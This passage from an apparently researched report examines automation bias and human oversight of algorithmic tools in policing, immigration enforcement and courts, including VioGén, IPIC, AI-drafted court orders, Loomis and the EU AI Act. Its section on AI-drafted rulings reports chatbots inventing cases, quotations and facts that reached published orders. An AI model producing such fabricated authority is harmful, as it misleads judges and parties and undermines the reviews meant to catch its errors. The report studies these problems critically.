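To show that officers relied too heavily on the software, a reviewer would need to find that they had evidence of greater danger and kept the low rating anyway. They may have had such evidence in some of the 55 cases. In others, the woman may have been too frightened to describe the worst of the violence, and an officer working without software could have made the same mistake. A review that starts from killings also leaves out the women whom officers protected by raising a rating.

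The ministry defended VioGén by arguing that killings are too rare to predict accurately. By its count, about 0.03 percent of the 814,000 women assessed had later been killed. It also credited the system with helping to reduce repeat attacks, which had fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent. The point about rarity is sound, but the fall in repeat attacks is weaker evidence because Spain was also changing its courts and victim services in those years. Neither figure shows whether officers could have caught more of the software's mistakes.

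Less extreme outcomes are more informative about the ratings. According to ministry figures in the same investigation, about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. An officer who accepts a "low" rating can therefore expect about one woman in seven to report further harm. Whether that makes the rating wrong depends on how much risk the ministry counts as low.

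In January 2025 the ministry introduced an overhauled version, VioGén 2, which abolished the negligible level. A woman who would once have been rated negligible now gets at least the measures for low risk. This limits the damage when the software underestimates danger, even if officers never become more willing to override it. The 95 percent figure therefore describes a system that police no longer use.

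### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia, which runs its own prisons, has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Prison staff complete a questionnaire, with 43 items in the full version, and the tool rates a prisoner's risk of several outcomes, including violent reoffending and failing to return from leave. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in December 2021 that staff departed from the tool's rating in 3.2 percent of cases.

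That rate is lower than any override rate from a court, but it measures how often staff reject a prediction of risk, and the decision about leave or parole comes later. A prison team can accept that a man is high risk and still support a short supervised leave, perhaps because his sentence is nearly over. The comparable figure for judges would be how often they dispute a defendant's risk level, which court records don't include.

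Prison staff and Spanish police also supply the answers used to calculate the score. An officer who thinks a woman is in serious danger can answer yes to a question about threats when he is unsure, and the software may then give the rating he already had in mind. His decision is recorded as accepting the software's rating, even though he used his own judgment. Judges usually get the score after someone else has calculated it, so they can record disagreement only by overriding it.

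### How a British caseworker accepts or rejects

The UK Home Office, which runs immigration enforcement, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). IPIC applies fixed rules to government records, including people's nationality, health markers, criminal history and past detention, and recommends people for particular actions. The Home Office has told inspectors that these actions include detaining someone who comes to a reporting center.

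Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by a London campaign group, describes the screens in detail. Its main evidence is a set of redacted training manuals that the Home Office released after freedom-of-information requests.

First a manager sets up a work group for one type of action. In some versions the manager can filter the cases, for example by age or nationality. A caseworker then opens a recommendation and sees tabs covering the person's details, travel documents, reporting, barriers to removal, family, vulnerability and the harm they are thought to pose. In most of the manuals, caseworkers are also told to check two other databases, but not what to look for there or how to weigh it.

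The caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation or, in most versions, puts it on hold. Accepting requires no explanation, but to reject, the caseworker must pick a reason from a drop-down menu. In the version for preparing removals, one option is "reason not listed", and a written explanation is optional. In the version for sharing cases with other government bodies, a written explanation appears to be compulsory when no listed reason fits.

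| | Accepting | Rejecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | None | A reason from a menu, sometimes with a written explanation |
| Work afterwards | Enter the action in the main casework system | Update other records so that the tool doesn't recommend the person again |
| Time to change the decision, in several versions | 5 days | 20 days |

In October 2024, Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argued that this design pushes officials to accept recommendations. The group asked what would stop officials with backlogs to clear from approving recommendations because it is "so much easier and less work" than examining them critically.

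Caseworkers do much of that extra work before they reach the drop-down menu. Suppose a caseworker gets 60 recommendations a day, a proper check of the databases takes eight minutes, and picking a reason takes 20 seconds. Checking every case would take eight hours, while picking reasons for ten rejections would take just over three minutes. If the Home Office made caseworkers explain acceptances too, accepting would no longer skip the step of giving a reason, but caseworkers would still have nearly all of the incentive to skip the check.

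Having to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation can still matter in doubtful cases, because a person who can't quite say what is wrong with it may accept it to avoid the question. But the table shows that accepting can also take work. For example, a caseworker who accepts a recommendation for digital reporting has to set up the arrangement by hand. A caseworker who only wanted to save effort might sometimes do better to reject.

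The time limits can also be interpreted in different ways. Privacy International treats the longer period for changing a rejection as another nudge toward acceptance, since managers and caseworkers have more time to reverse it. Yet a caseworker may find it easier to reject a doubtful recommendation if she knows she has 20 days to change the decision. The shorter period for acceptances may reflect a wish to act on them quickly. Whatever its purpose, the difference matters to the person concerned, because a mistaken acceptance is more dangerous than a mistaken rejection and there is less time to correct it.

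### The Home Office's reply and the complaint

During an earlier dispute over the release of documents, the Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it has "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It added that IPIC only suggests which cases to work on, and that nothing happens to a person until staff enter the action in another system (ICO, *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice*, 2024).

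The absence of acceptance targets addresses only part of the criticism, because an official with a target for the number of cases completed could have just as strong a reason to accept recommendations without checking them. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets" but doesn't document any for IPIC staff, so an effect of workload is reasonable to suspect but not established.

One manual also tells managers to inform the team that runs the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". Privacy International's account mentions no matching instruction about too many acceptances. The instruction is sensible because a sudden run of rejections can reveal a faulty rule, but a caseworker who knows about it might conclude that rejections attract attention.

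The closest thing to evidence about actual decisions is the Home Office's own evaluation of an IPIC pilot. Its released summary mentions an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. Privacy International takes this as a sign that the department recognized the risk of rubber-stamping. The increase could equally mean that the tool proposed more suitable cases, as it was built to do.

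The same evaluation found that staff chose "not listed" as their reason disproportionately often when they rejected a recommendation, and it proposed changing the list. The list may have lacked the reasons staff needed, or staff may have picked the quickest option. Judges in Kentucky could also satisfy the rule about giving reasons with a couple of words. When a requirement to give reasons is this easy to meet, it doesn't deter many rejections, and auditors learn little about why they happened.

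The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sided with the Home Office in the 2024 dispute. It accepted that IPIC only makes recommendations, and let the department keep the remaining material secret so that people couldn't use it to avoid enforcement. The ICO ruled on access to documents and didn't examine how carefully caseworkers reviewed their cases.

Privacy International filed its broader complaint on August 18, 2025, asking the regulator to investigate and stop the Home Office from using the tools. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome in May 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed. The tool seems to have remained in service,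 since Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, listed it that October among the systems that the immigration authorities were trialing or using.

### A recommendation the tool could not make

The Home Office used a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, to review people on immigration bail who wore GPS ankle tags. Staff must review each case at least every three months. The tool gave a red result for keeping the tag or a green one for moving the person to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner, but it could never recommend ending the monitoring.

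According to Privacy International, the Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews between May 22 and August 14, 2023, when it says it used the tool in every case. It ended monitoring in 0.9 percent of them, or about 16 cases. The group considers this evidence of poor human oversight, but the rate might have been very low without the tool, because the law requires the Home Office to monitor people facing deportation unless doing so is impractical or would breach their human rights. Comparing these reviews with those from before November 2022, when staff began using the tool, would help show whether it lowered the rate.

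Even so, the missing option reveals a weakness in acceptance rates that IPIC's design does not. An official choosing between red and green may never consider whether the person needs a tracker at all. If she accepts the better of the two, an auditor will record a correct acceptance, even though the best decision, no tracker, was not offered.

The process also made it harder to loosen monitoring than to keep it in place. Moving someone to the handheld device required approval from a senior official, who could send the case back. For decisions to keep someone on an ankle tag, the manuals mention only feedback on the review. The tool supplied the wording of the decision, including the phrase "I have decided it is proportionate". A written reason normally gives an auditor some evidence that an official thought about the case, but here an official could produce one by accepting the software's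 draft.

The Home Office says it stopped using this tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter to one person's lawyers that mentions a support tool. But the letter describes an earlier review whose date is redacted, so it doesn't show whether the tool was used after August 2023. The department's January 2025 bail policy still said that staff might have access to such a tool.

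### The missing accuracy figures

None of these records shows how often staff accepted a recommendation they should have rejected. For VioGén, an analyst could at least compare ratings with later reports of violence, as the ministry has done. IPIC is harder to check because many of its recommendations don't predict anything. If a caseworker accepts a recommendation to detain someone, no later event will show whether detention was right. A reviewer would have to check the file for something that should have prevented it, such as a serious illness or a pending claim.

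The Home Office does some checking of this sort. Managers in the data-sharing version review a sample of accepted and rejected cases, and government inspectors reported in 2021 that staff there sampled 100 cases a month. The department also tests a random sample of data from its rules each year. Privacy International reports no error rate from any of these checks. A manager who can see the caseworker's decision may also be inclined to agree with it, so the most useful sample would go to a second official who sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision.

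### Why agency staff and judges differ

Time pressure does little to explain the agencies' high acceptance rates, because Kentucky's judges also had only a few minutes per case and overrode most recommendations. Having to give a reason for an override doesn't explain much either, since overrides at ICE went mostly in one direction.

Differences in rank and independence fit the evidence better. An ICE supervisor could overrule an officer who wanted to release someone, and a British official could send back a caseworker's decision to remove an ankle tag. A Kentucky judge's bail decision takes effect without such a review. A junior employee may also reasonably treat a recommendation from her department's software as an instruction, as ICE officers may have done in 2017.

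The distance between a recommendation and existing practice probably matters at least as much. Kentucky's legislature wrote its recommendation to change what judges were doing, so frequent overrides were almost guaranteed. Agencies tend to adjust their tools toward what staff already do, as ICE did in 2013. According to IPIC's manuals, staff give reasons for rejecting recommendations so that the Home Office can find problems in the rules and data. Fixing those problems should raise the acceptance rate.

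## Case reports: AI-drafted text in courts

The Home Office's tool for reviewing ankle tags gave staff some ready-made wording for their decisions. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an entire court order, with facts, legal argument, citations and a conclusion.

A judge who is given a risk score still has to think of reasons for her decision, but an AI draft includes the reasons, so she can approve it without working out her own. The draft also looks finished. A polished opinion used to be some evidence that a person had read the cases it cited, but a chatbot can write fluently about a case that doesn't exist, an error known as a hallucination.

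A draft also takes much longer to check than a score. Suppose an opinion cites 40 decisions. Confirming that they exist might take 30 seconds each, or 20 minutes in all. Reading enough of each decision to see whether it supports the point might take ten minutes, or nearly seven hours for all 40. These checks cover only what the draft contains, so the judge also has to know the file to notice that the draft omits one side's best argument.

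Judges have long signed opinions that their law clerks drafted. A clerk who wrote the draft has normally read the cases and can answer questions about them. If the clerk got the text from a chatbot, the judge may assume she has read the cases when nobody has.

### Two federal orders withdrawn in 2025

On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about errors in his opinion. According to a letter to Neals from Senator Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the lawyers found that the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that its sources didn't contain, quoted words that weren't in the decisions it cited, and said that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them. Neals withdrew the opinion the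 day after the lawyers wrote to him. His corrected version in August reached the same result, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

Neals (2025) told the office that administers the federal courts that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. His chambers prohibited this, but he had only stated the rule verbally. Every draft was supposed to go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but this early draft reached the public docket without that review.

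Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, gave a similar account of a temporary restraining order he issued on July 20, 2025. Senator Grassley said in a speech (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*) that the order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted a statute, and referred to sworn declarations by people who appeared nowhere in the case. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that staff had then posted a draft that hadn't gone through final review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight."

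In both chambers, the person using the AI evidently didn't check its output against the sources, and the later review that should have caught the errors didn't happen. The intern and the clerk probably wanted to save work, but neither judge's letter gives their reasons. It's also unclear whether anyone skipped the review to save effort. Someone may have posted the wrong file by mistake, in which case nobody read the draft and decided to trust it.

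The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the rulings, but neither letter explains how a judge came to sign a draft he hadn't reviewed. Automation bias could have contributed, and so could the habit of signing whatever trusted staff put forward, which doesn't depend on AI.

The errors came to light because the other side had lawyers who knew the case. CorMedix's lawyers could recognize a statement their clients hadn't made. Grassley worried that if the same thing had happened to a poor or self-represented party, "the truth may never have come to light."

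### Quebec and Nevada

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment cited case law that didn't exist. According to National Magazine's *Where’s the source for this?*, the judgment was for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. The defendants are appealing and allege that the invented case law includes Supreme Court of Canada decisions.

If they are right, the judge failed to make sure that the cited decisions existed. But nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. The citations could have come from a chatbot, an assistant or one of the parties' submissions. Any claim that the judge used AI to save effort is therefore a guess.

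The findings are firmer in a second Quebec case, although it involves an arbitrator, a private decision-maker who settles a dispute in place of a court. Ziegler and Cyr (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, report that the court set aside his award because invented authorities were central to his reasoning. The court found that he had in effect handed the drafting of his reasons to someone or something else. The judge, quoted in Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision*, said that such citations "can only be identified as false after careful examination." They are hard to identify partly because a search that finds nothing might only mean that the database is incomplete.

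The arbitrator did not check his own sources. The court found that he had delegated his reasons, which comes closer to showing saved effort than anything in the other cases, but it inferred the use of AI from the false references. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the court also made clear that an award can stand if AI played only a minor or secondary part.

The Nevada case drew attention for its ruling on judicial immunity, but it contains almost no evidence about what the judge did. A man named Phillips sued a state judge, claiming that she had turned his case over entirely to AI and used no judgment of her own. The federal judge Gloria Navarro held that judicial immunity protected the state judge anyway, because issuing a decision in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's job, even if the judge does it badly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling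 to AI and still can't be sued* (August 2026). Navarro didn't decide whether the state judge had used AI, so it is only an allegation that she failed to check AI output or saved any effort by using it.

The ruling bears on a judge's incentive to check drafts, because immunity means the judge won't have to pay damages for approving a bad one. But immunity also protects judges who write every word themselves, and a bad draft can still lead to a reversal on appeal or a public embarrassment like Neals's.

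### Counting invented citations

Lawyers and self-represented people have had this problem for longer than judges. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), it had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

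The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. At that pace the quarter would end near 200, but new decisions presumably take time to reach the database, so the real drop is probably smaller. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may have stopped writing about these errors because they no longer find them surprising.

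Charlotin doesn't consider invented citations a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That seems right about the cases courts have caught. According to a separate article in National Magazine, however, the data include only what judges notice and write about, so invented citations that get past the judge and both parties are not counted.

An invented citation is also one of the easiest AI errors to prove, because anyone can show that the case doesn't exist. A draft can overstate what a real case decided, or summarize nine arguments fairly and omit the tenth. Such errors could do more harm and are much less likely to be recorded in a database. If newer models invent fewer cases but still make subtle mistakes, the number of recorded errors will fall faster than the actual number.

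Nobody counts the AI-assisted drafts that were sound. Two withdrawn federal orders could be the only faulty ones among thousands, or just the two that opposing lawyers caught. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Senator Grassley that it didn't systematically track even the incidents in which judges took action over AI in filings. Without the number of AI-assisted drafts and an independent check of a random sample, nobody can calculate how often judges approve faulty ones.

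### How many judges use AI

The best available survey is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers contacted 502 randomly chosen federal judges in late 2025, and of the 112 who replied, more than 60 percent said they had used generative AI in their judicial work (LawNext, *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work*, 2026).

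Only 22.4 percent of the federal judges in the study, or about 25, used AI weekly or daily, and over a third had never used it for work. Legal research was the most common use in chambers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that one in three judges permitted or encouraged their staff to use AI, 20 percent prohibited it and nearly 18 percent discouraged it.

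The survey's random sample makes it better than a poll of volunteers, but nearly four in five judges didn't answer, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to respond. The survey is also a year old. Judges can report only the AI use they know about. If Neals had answered a survey in early July 2025, he would presumably have said that nobody in his chambers used ChatGPT.

Courts have begun to supply their own AI tools. The blog Abusive Discretion, citing a May 2026 CalMatters report, describes a pilot in the Los Angeles and Riverside county courts of a tool that drafts orders and research memos, mainly in civil cases. Quebec's Superior Court ran a more restricted trial with 22 volunteer judges from December 2025 to March 2026. The court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) records 893 sessions, more than half of them with a writing assistant that revised text. The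 court didn't authorize the tools to draft judgments or interpret the law. Evaluators found one hallucination in 90 test questions, and it came from the tool meant for checking citations.

No judge in the Quebec trial reported that AI had influenced a decision. That is reassuring about how the judges understood their work, but they could have been influenced without noticing. According to the full Superior Court of Québec report, the court had planned a control group but couldn't support one, so there was no comparison with similar judges working without the tools. The report also says several judges had already been using consumer chatbots on their own, which is a good argument for offering something safer.

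### Rules about who writes the reasons

In September 2026 Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines for judges. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that they allow a judge to use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text she has already written, to do some administrative work, or to find information in specified sources. She may not use it to assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome or write the reasons. She must verify whatever it produces, and "no error can be attributed to the tool used."

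*Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026) presents these rules as recommendations. Dmitry Shniger, a lawyer interviewed in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), objects that they list prohibitions without explaining how to use AI properly. His objection is slightly overstated, since the guidelines do name some permitted tasks. But the instruction to "verify everything" is slow to follow, and a judge with a full docket could use advice on which checks matter most.

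Norway is also debating which uses of AI to allow judges. Its courts administration has proposed letting them use AI for draft summaries of the facts, proofreading, consistency checks and templates based on earlier cases. The Norwegian bar association warned in October 2026 that this risks automation bias. According to Gräsberg (2026), in *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI*, the association thinks a well-written and apparently balanced draft can frame the later analysis, even if the judge meant to use AI only as a tool. The association would allow AI to polish the language after the judge has finished the text.

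The warning is plausible, given the Spanish experiment with invented criminal cases and the experiment with biased writing assistants. But neither used judges or full-length drafts, and a judge who has sat through a trial knows far more about the case than someone who has read seven witness statements.

Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes interviews in which judges who were early adopters said they had experimented with AI-drafted opinions, but only after independently deciding the case. Deciding first should keep the draft from influencing the outcome, but it protects the reasoning less. A judge sometimes discovers while writing that her decision doesn't hold up, and she may miss this if a chatbot writes a persuasive justification for her.

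US courts have relied mostly on instructions. Interim guidance sent to all federal courts on July 31, 2025 cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI and recommends that users independently verify everything it produces. Neals and Wingate already had rules requiring review when the faulty drafts went out, but a draft could still reach the docket without being reviewed.

Wingate's new procedure is more promising. A second law clerk now reviews every draft before he sees it, and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. An invented case can't be printed, so the judge can spot one by its missing printout with little extra work. In British Columbia, Justice David Masuhara asks the parties for complete decisions instead of just names and citations. In one submission he saw, the other side could find only one of the 20 cited cases, and that was the decision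 under review. Both methods provide the text of each case, but someone still has to read it to check that it supports the argument.

### A tool for cases that get very little review

Banning AI from judicial reasoning makes most sense if judges would otherwise reason carefully, but in debt collection cases they often don't have time. Fewer than 9 percent of defendants in California debt cases respond to the suit. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, and the court is supposed to check that the company's paperwork meets about a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues estimate in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* that staff can have as little as four minutes for a file that averages 55 pages.

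Their team, mostly at Stanford, audited 100 cases in which a California court had granted default judgment. The court should have required the company to amend its papers in 37 cases, reduced the amount in four, and refused judgment in another four. In another random sample of 100 requests, the court rejected none over these requirements, though six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. None of these mistakes involved AI.

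The researchers built an assistant that marks each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied". It first extracts passages from the filings, and a program confirms that the passages appear in them. The assistant then writes a short explanation with links to the pages. The reviewer can check a quotation with a click, which is much easier than testing the argument of a drafted opinion. The assistant may still choose the wrong passage or miss a contradictory one.

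To test it, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant, with ten minutes per case. Those who had it were right about 5 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time per requirement. It helped more with some defects than with others:

| Remedy the defect calls for | Defective cases caught, unaided | Defective cases caught, with assistant | Sound cases accepted, unaided | Sound cases accepted, with assistant |
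| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse judgment | 79% | 86% | 81% | 91% |
| Reduce the amount | 58% | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| Amend the papers | 88% | 86% | 70% | 82% |

The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements tested, so a student who followed it blindly would have done better, on average, than one who worked without it. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI-drafted opinions.

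The results show some signs of omission errors. Students with the assistant caught 16 of the 24 defects involving the debtor's address, while the unaided group caught 18. Of the 17 defects involving the balance owed, students with the assistant caught 13 and the unaided group caught 14. Those differences are far too small to establish a pattern. The experiment also recorded any requirement a student hadn't finished in time as satisfied, which may have made the slower, unaided group look worse at catching defects.

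However, the students had an explicit checklist and more time than court staff, and even without help they rejected far more defective cases than the court had. The assistant might make a bigger difference in a court that currently rejects almost nothing, or staff with four minutes per file might stop opening the links and approve whatever it marks as satisfied. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that a four-hour session can't reveal over-reliance that develops over weeks or months, and they plan a year-long study at the court before deploying the tool permanently.

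## Legal safeguards and tests of remedies

Worledge and colleagues plan to study their assistant for a year before a court adopts it permanently. Lawmakers, by contrast, have required written warnings, a human decision-maker or stated reasons, mostly without first testing whether these safeguards help people reject bad recommendations and keep accepting good ones. Researchers have since tested some of them, usually on students or online volunteers.

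### Written warnings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, with conditions. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The trial judge rejected probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk assessment tools suggesting that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend." Loomis objected that the company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret and that the score describes groups, not him.

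The court upheld the sentence but ordered that any presentence report with a COMPAS score carry a written advisement. Judges must read that the company has not disclosed how the tool weighs its factors, that scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals, that some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.

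Judges also may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. That explanation is easy to give, since almost every sentencing file contains a serious charge or a criminal record. The judge in Loomis's case said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but such accounts can be unreliable, as they were for the pilots who "remembered" cues that never appeared.

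*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the court's remedy on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to a summary from Max Planck Law, the warnings changed how likely participants thought defendants were to reoffend and how confident they felt, but not whether they would grant bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Putting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, nor did adding that the machine's predictions weren't very accurate. A person's estimate can change without changing their decision if it stays on the same side of their threshold for granting bail.

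A stronger treatment changed decisions but did not improve them. Participants who got feedback, payment for accuracy and strong graphical warnings followed the machine less often, but they did so in the cases where it was closer to the truth.

That is a predictable risk with any warning that covers every case alike. A judge who reads that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders doesn't learn by how much, or whether it has done so for the offender in front of her. She can trust all the scores a little less, but she is no better at telling which are accurate. It might help her more to know how many local people with the same score went on to reoffend.

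Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) are more hopeful. Their guide for the British public sector, *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, reports emerging evidence from simulated trials that warning judges about a tool's low accuracy may counteract some automation bias. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's results support this for estimates of risk, but not for decisions. Real judges would also see the same warning in file after file, and would presumably stop reading it.

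The *Loomis* court also quoted guidance in which Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with a risk tool in about 10 percent of cases and encouraged them to override it when appropriate. The guidance gives staff permission to disagree, which a list of the tool's flaws doesn't do. But a 10 percent override rate would be useless for checking on staff, because someone who rejected a random tenth of scores would meet it.

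### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Under the current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on its output automatically. Those people must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

A company could arguably meet the first duty with a paragraph in the manual, but users who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a court tool has a warning and an override button. To learn whether judges catch the tool's mistakes, someone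 would have to plant errors, perhaps in closed cases so that no defendant suffers, and count how many the judges notice. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands was an experiment of this kind.

Two competent people must separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. Skitka found that pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, which suggests that a second person may not help. But her pairs watched the same screen and shared responsibility for it, so two people who check a match without seeing each other's answers might do better.

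Courts don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to court tools from August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this, citing delays in the technical standards that companies need. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include helping judges research and apply the law and helping law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending. Different rules apply to systems already in use by then.

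| System with an Annex III use | When Article 14 applies |
| --- | --- |
| Enters the market or service from December 2, 2027 | Immediately |
| Already in use, with a significant design change after that date | After the change |
| Already in use, unchanged, for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 |
| Already in use, unchanged, for private organizations | Never, unless the design changes significantly |

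A court that adopts a risk tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore use it without these safeguards until August 2030. The Act may not cover simpler tools at all, because it applies to systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes those that only apply rules written by people. It is unclear whether a twelve-question sheet with fixed points, like the one Kentucky used, would count as AI.

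The July changes also softened the duty to train staff. Organizations using AI previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop it.

### What training can do

The change would matter more if training worked well. The best direct evidence comes from Skitka's experiment with 144 students, some of whom flew the simulator alone and some in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the monitor's instructions and two other groups that they must. They also taught one of those two groups about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Each session included six wrong instructions.

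| What students heard in training | Average commission errors out of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| They could verify instructions | 3.84 |
| They must verify instructions | 3.31 |
| They must verify, plus an explanation of the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Students who learned about the errors made about a third fewer commission errors than those with the ordinary training. Neither telling students to verify nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made a statistically clear difference. These results are discouraging for rules that tell judges to verify AI output, like the Quebec guidelines on generative AI.

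None of the training reduced omission errors, possibly because a student who gets a wrong instruction at least knows when to check something. If the monitor gives no alert, she can catch the problem only by constantly watching every gauge. Similarly, a well-trained judge can question a recommendation when she hears it, but she still won't know which page of the police report contains the threat that the tool did not account for.

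The best-trained students still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, even though they flew immediately after the lesson. The benefit might fade after months of mostly correct advice, and the experiment took place only in a laboratory. Its results fit the earlier reviewers' conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias, but they also suggest that employers will get more for their money by explaining the specific errors than by telling staff to be careful.

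### Requiring a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions the law authorizes, with safeguards such as a right to have a person step in. A separate directive sets a similar rule for criminal justice authorities.

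The word "solely" left a loophole, because an organization could have an employee approve every score and claim that a person had decided. The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman seeking a loan, and the bank refused her. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the refusal, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

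Judging how strongly someone draws on a score raises the same problem as interpreting an acceptance rate. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their incomes and debts, the score changed five decisions; if they would have refused 40, it changed 55. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, but that finding doesn't show how many applicants the bank would have refused without it. To find out, a bank would have to withhold the score in some cases, as Dane County did with the PSA.

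The SCHUFA ruling applies whether or not a bank shows automation bias. A bank that sensibly follows a very accurate score still draws strongly on it, so the applicant has a right to an explanation and a review.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows solely automated decisions in more cases than before, as long as people can find out about them, object and get a human to intervene.

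An official who approves a recommendation in five seconds without opening the file would presumably fail this test. One who reads the contrary evidence but discounts it for no good reason would probably pass, although she makes a commission error too. The rule may therefore stop organizations from passing off an approval given without review as a human decision, but it can't ensure that the human decides well.

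Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Requiring a human check then makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt, and gives the agency someone to blame when it fails. Green proposes that an agency show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it.

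The best reply is that a human decision-maker can be useful without catching every error. In Dane County, always following the PSA would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the officials imposed. A judge can also hear an objection that no questionnaire covers. And if a legislature kept the tool but repealed the requirement for a human decision, the tool would decide alone, which Green does not want.

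This reply works for Dane County, but it doesn't justify human oversight everywhere. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Whether a human check helps seems to depend on the tool, the court and what the person knows, so Green is right that agencies should have to produce evidence. But a weakness of his proposal is that if only new tools need supporting evidence, a court can keep making worse decisions without a tool and never have to defend them.

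### Reasons and accountability

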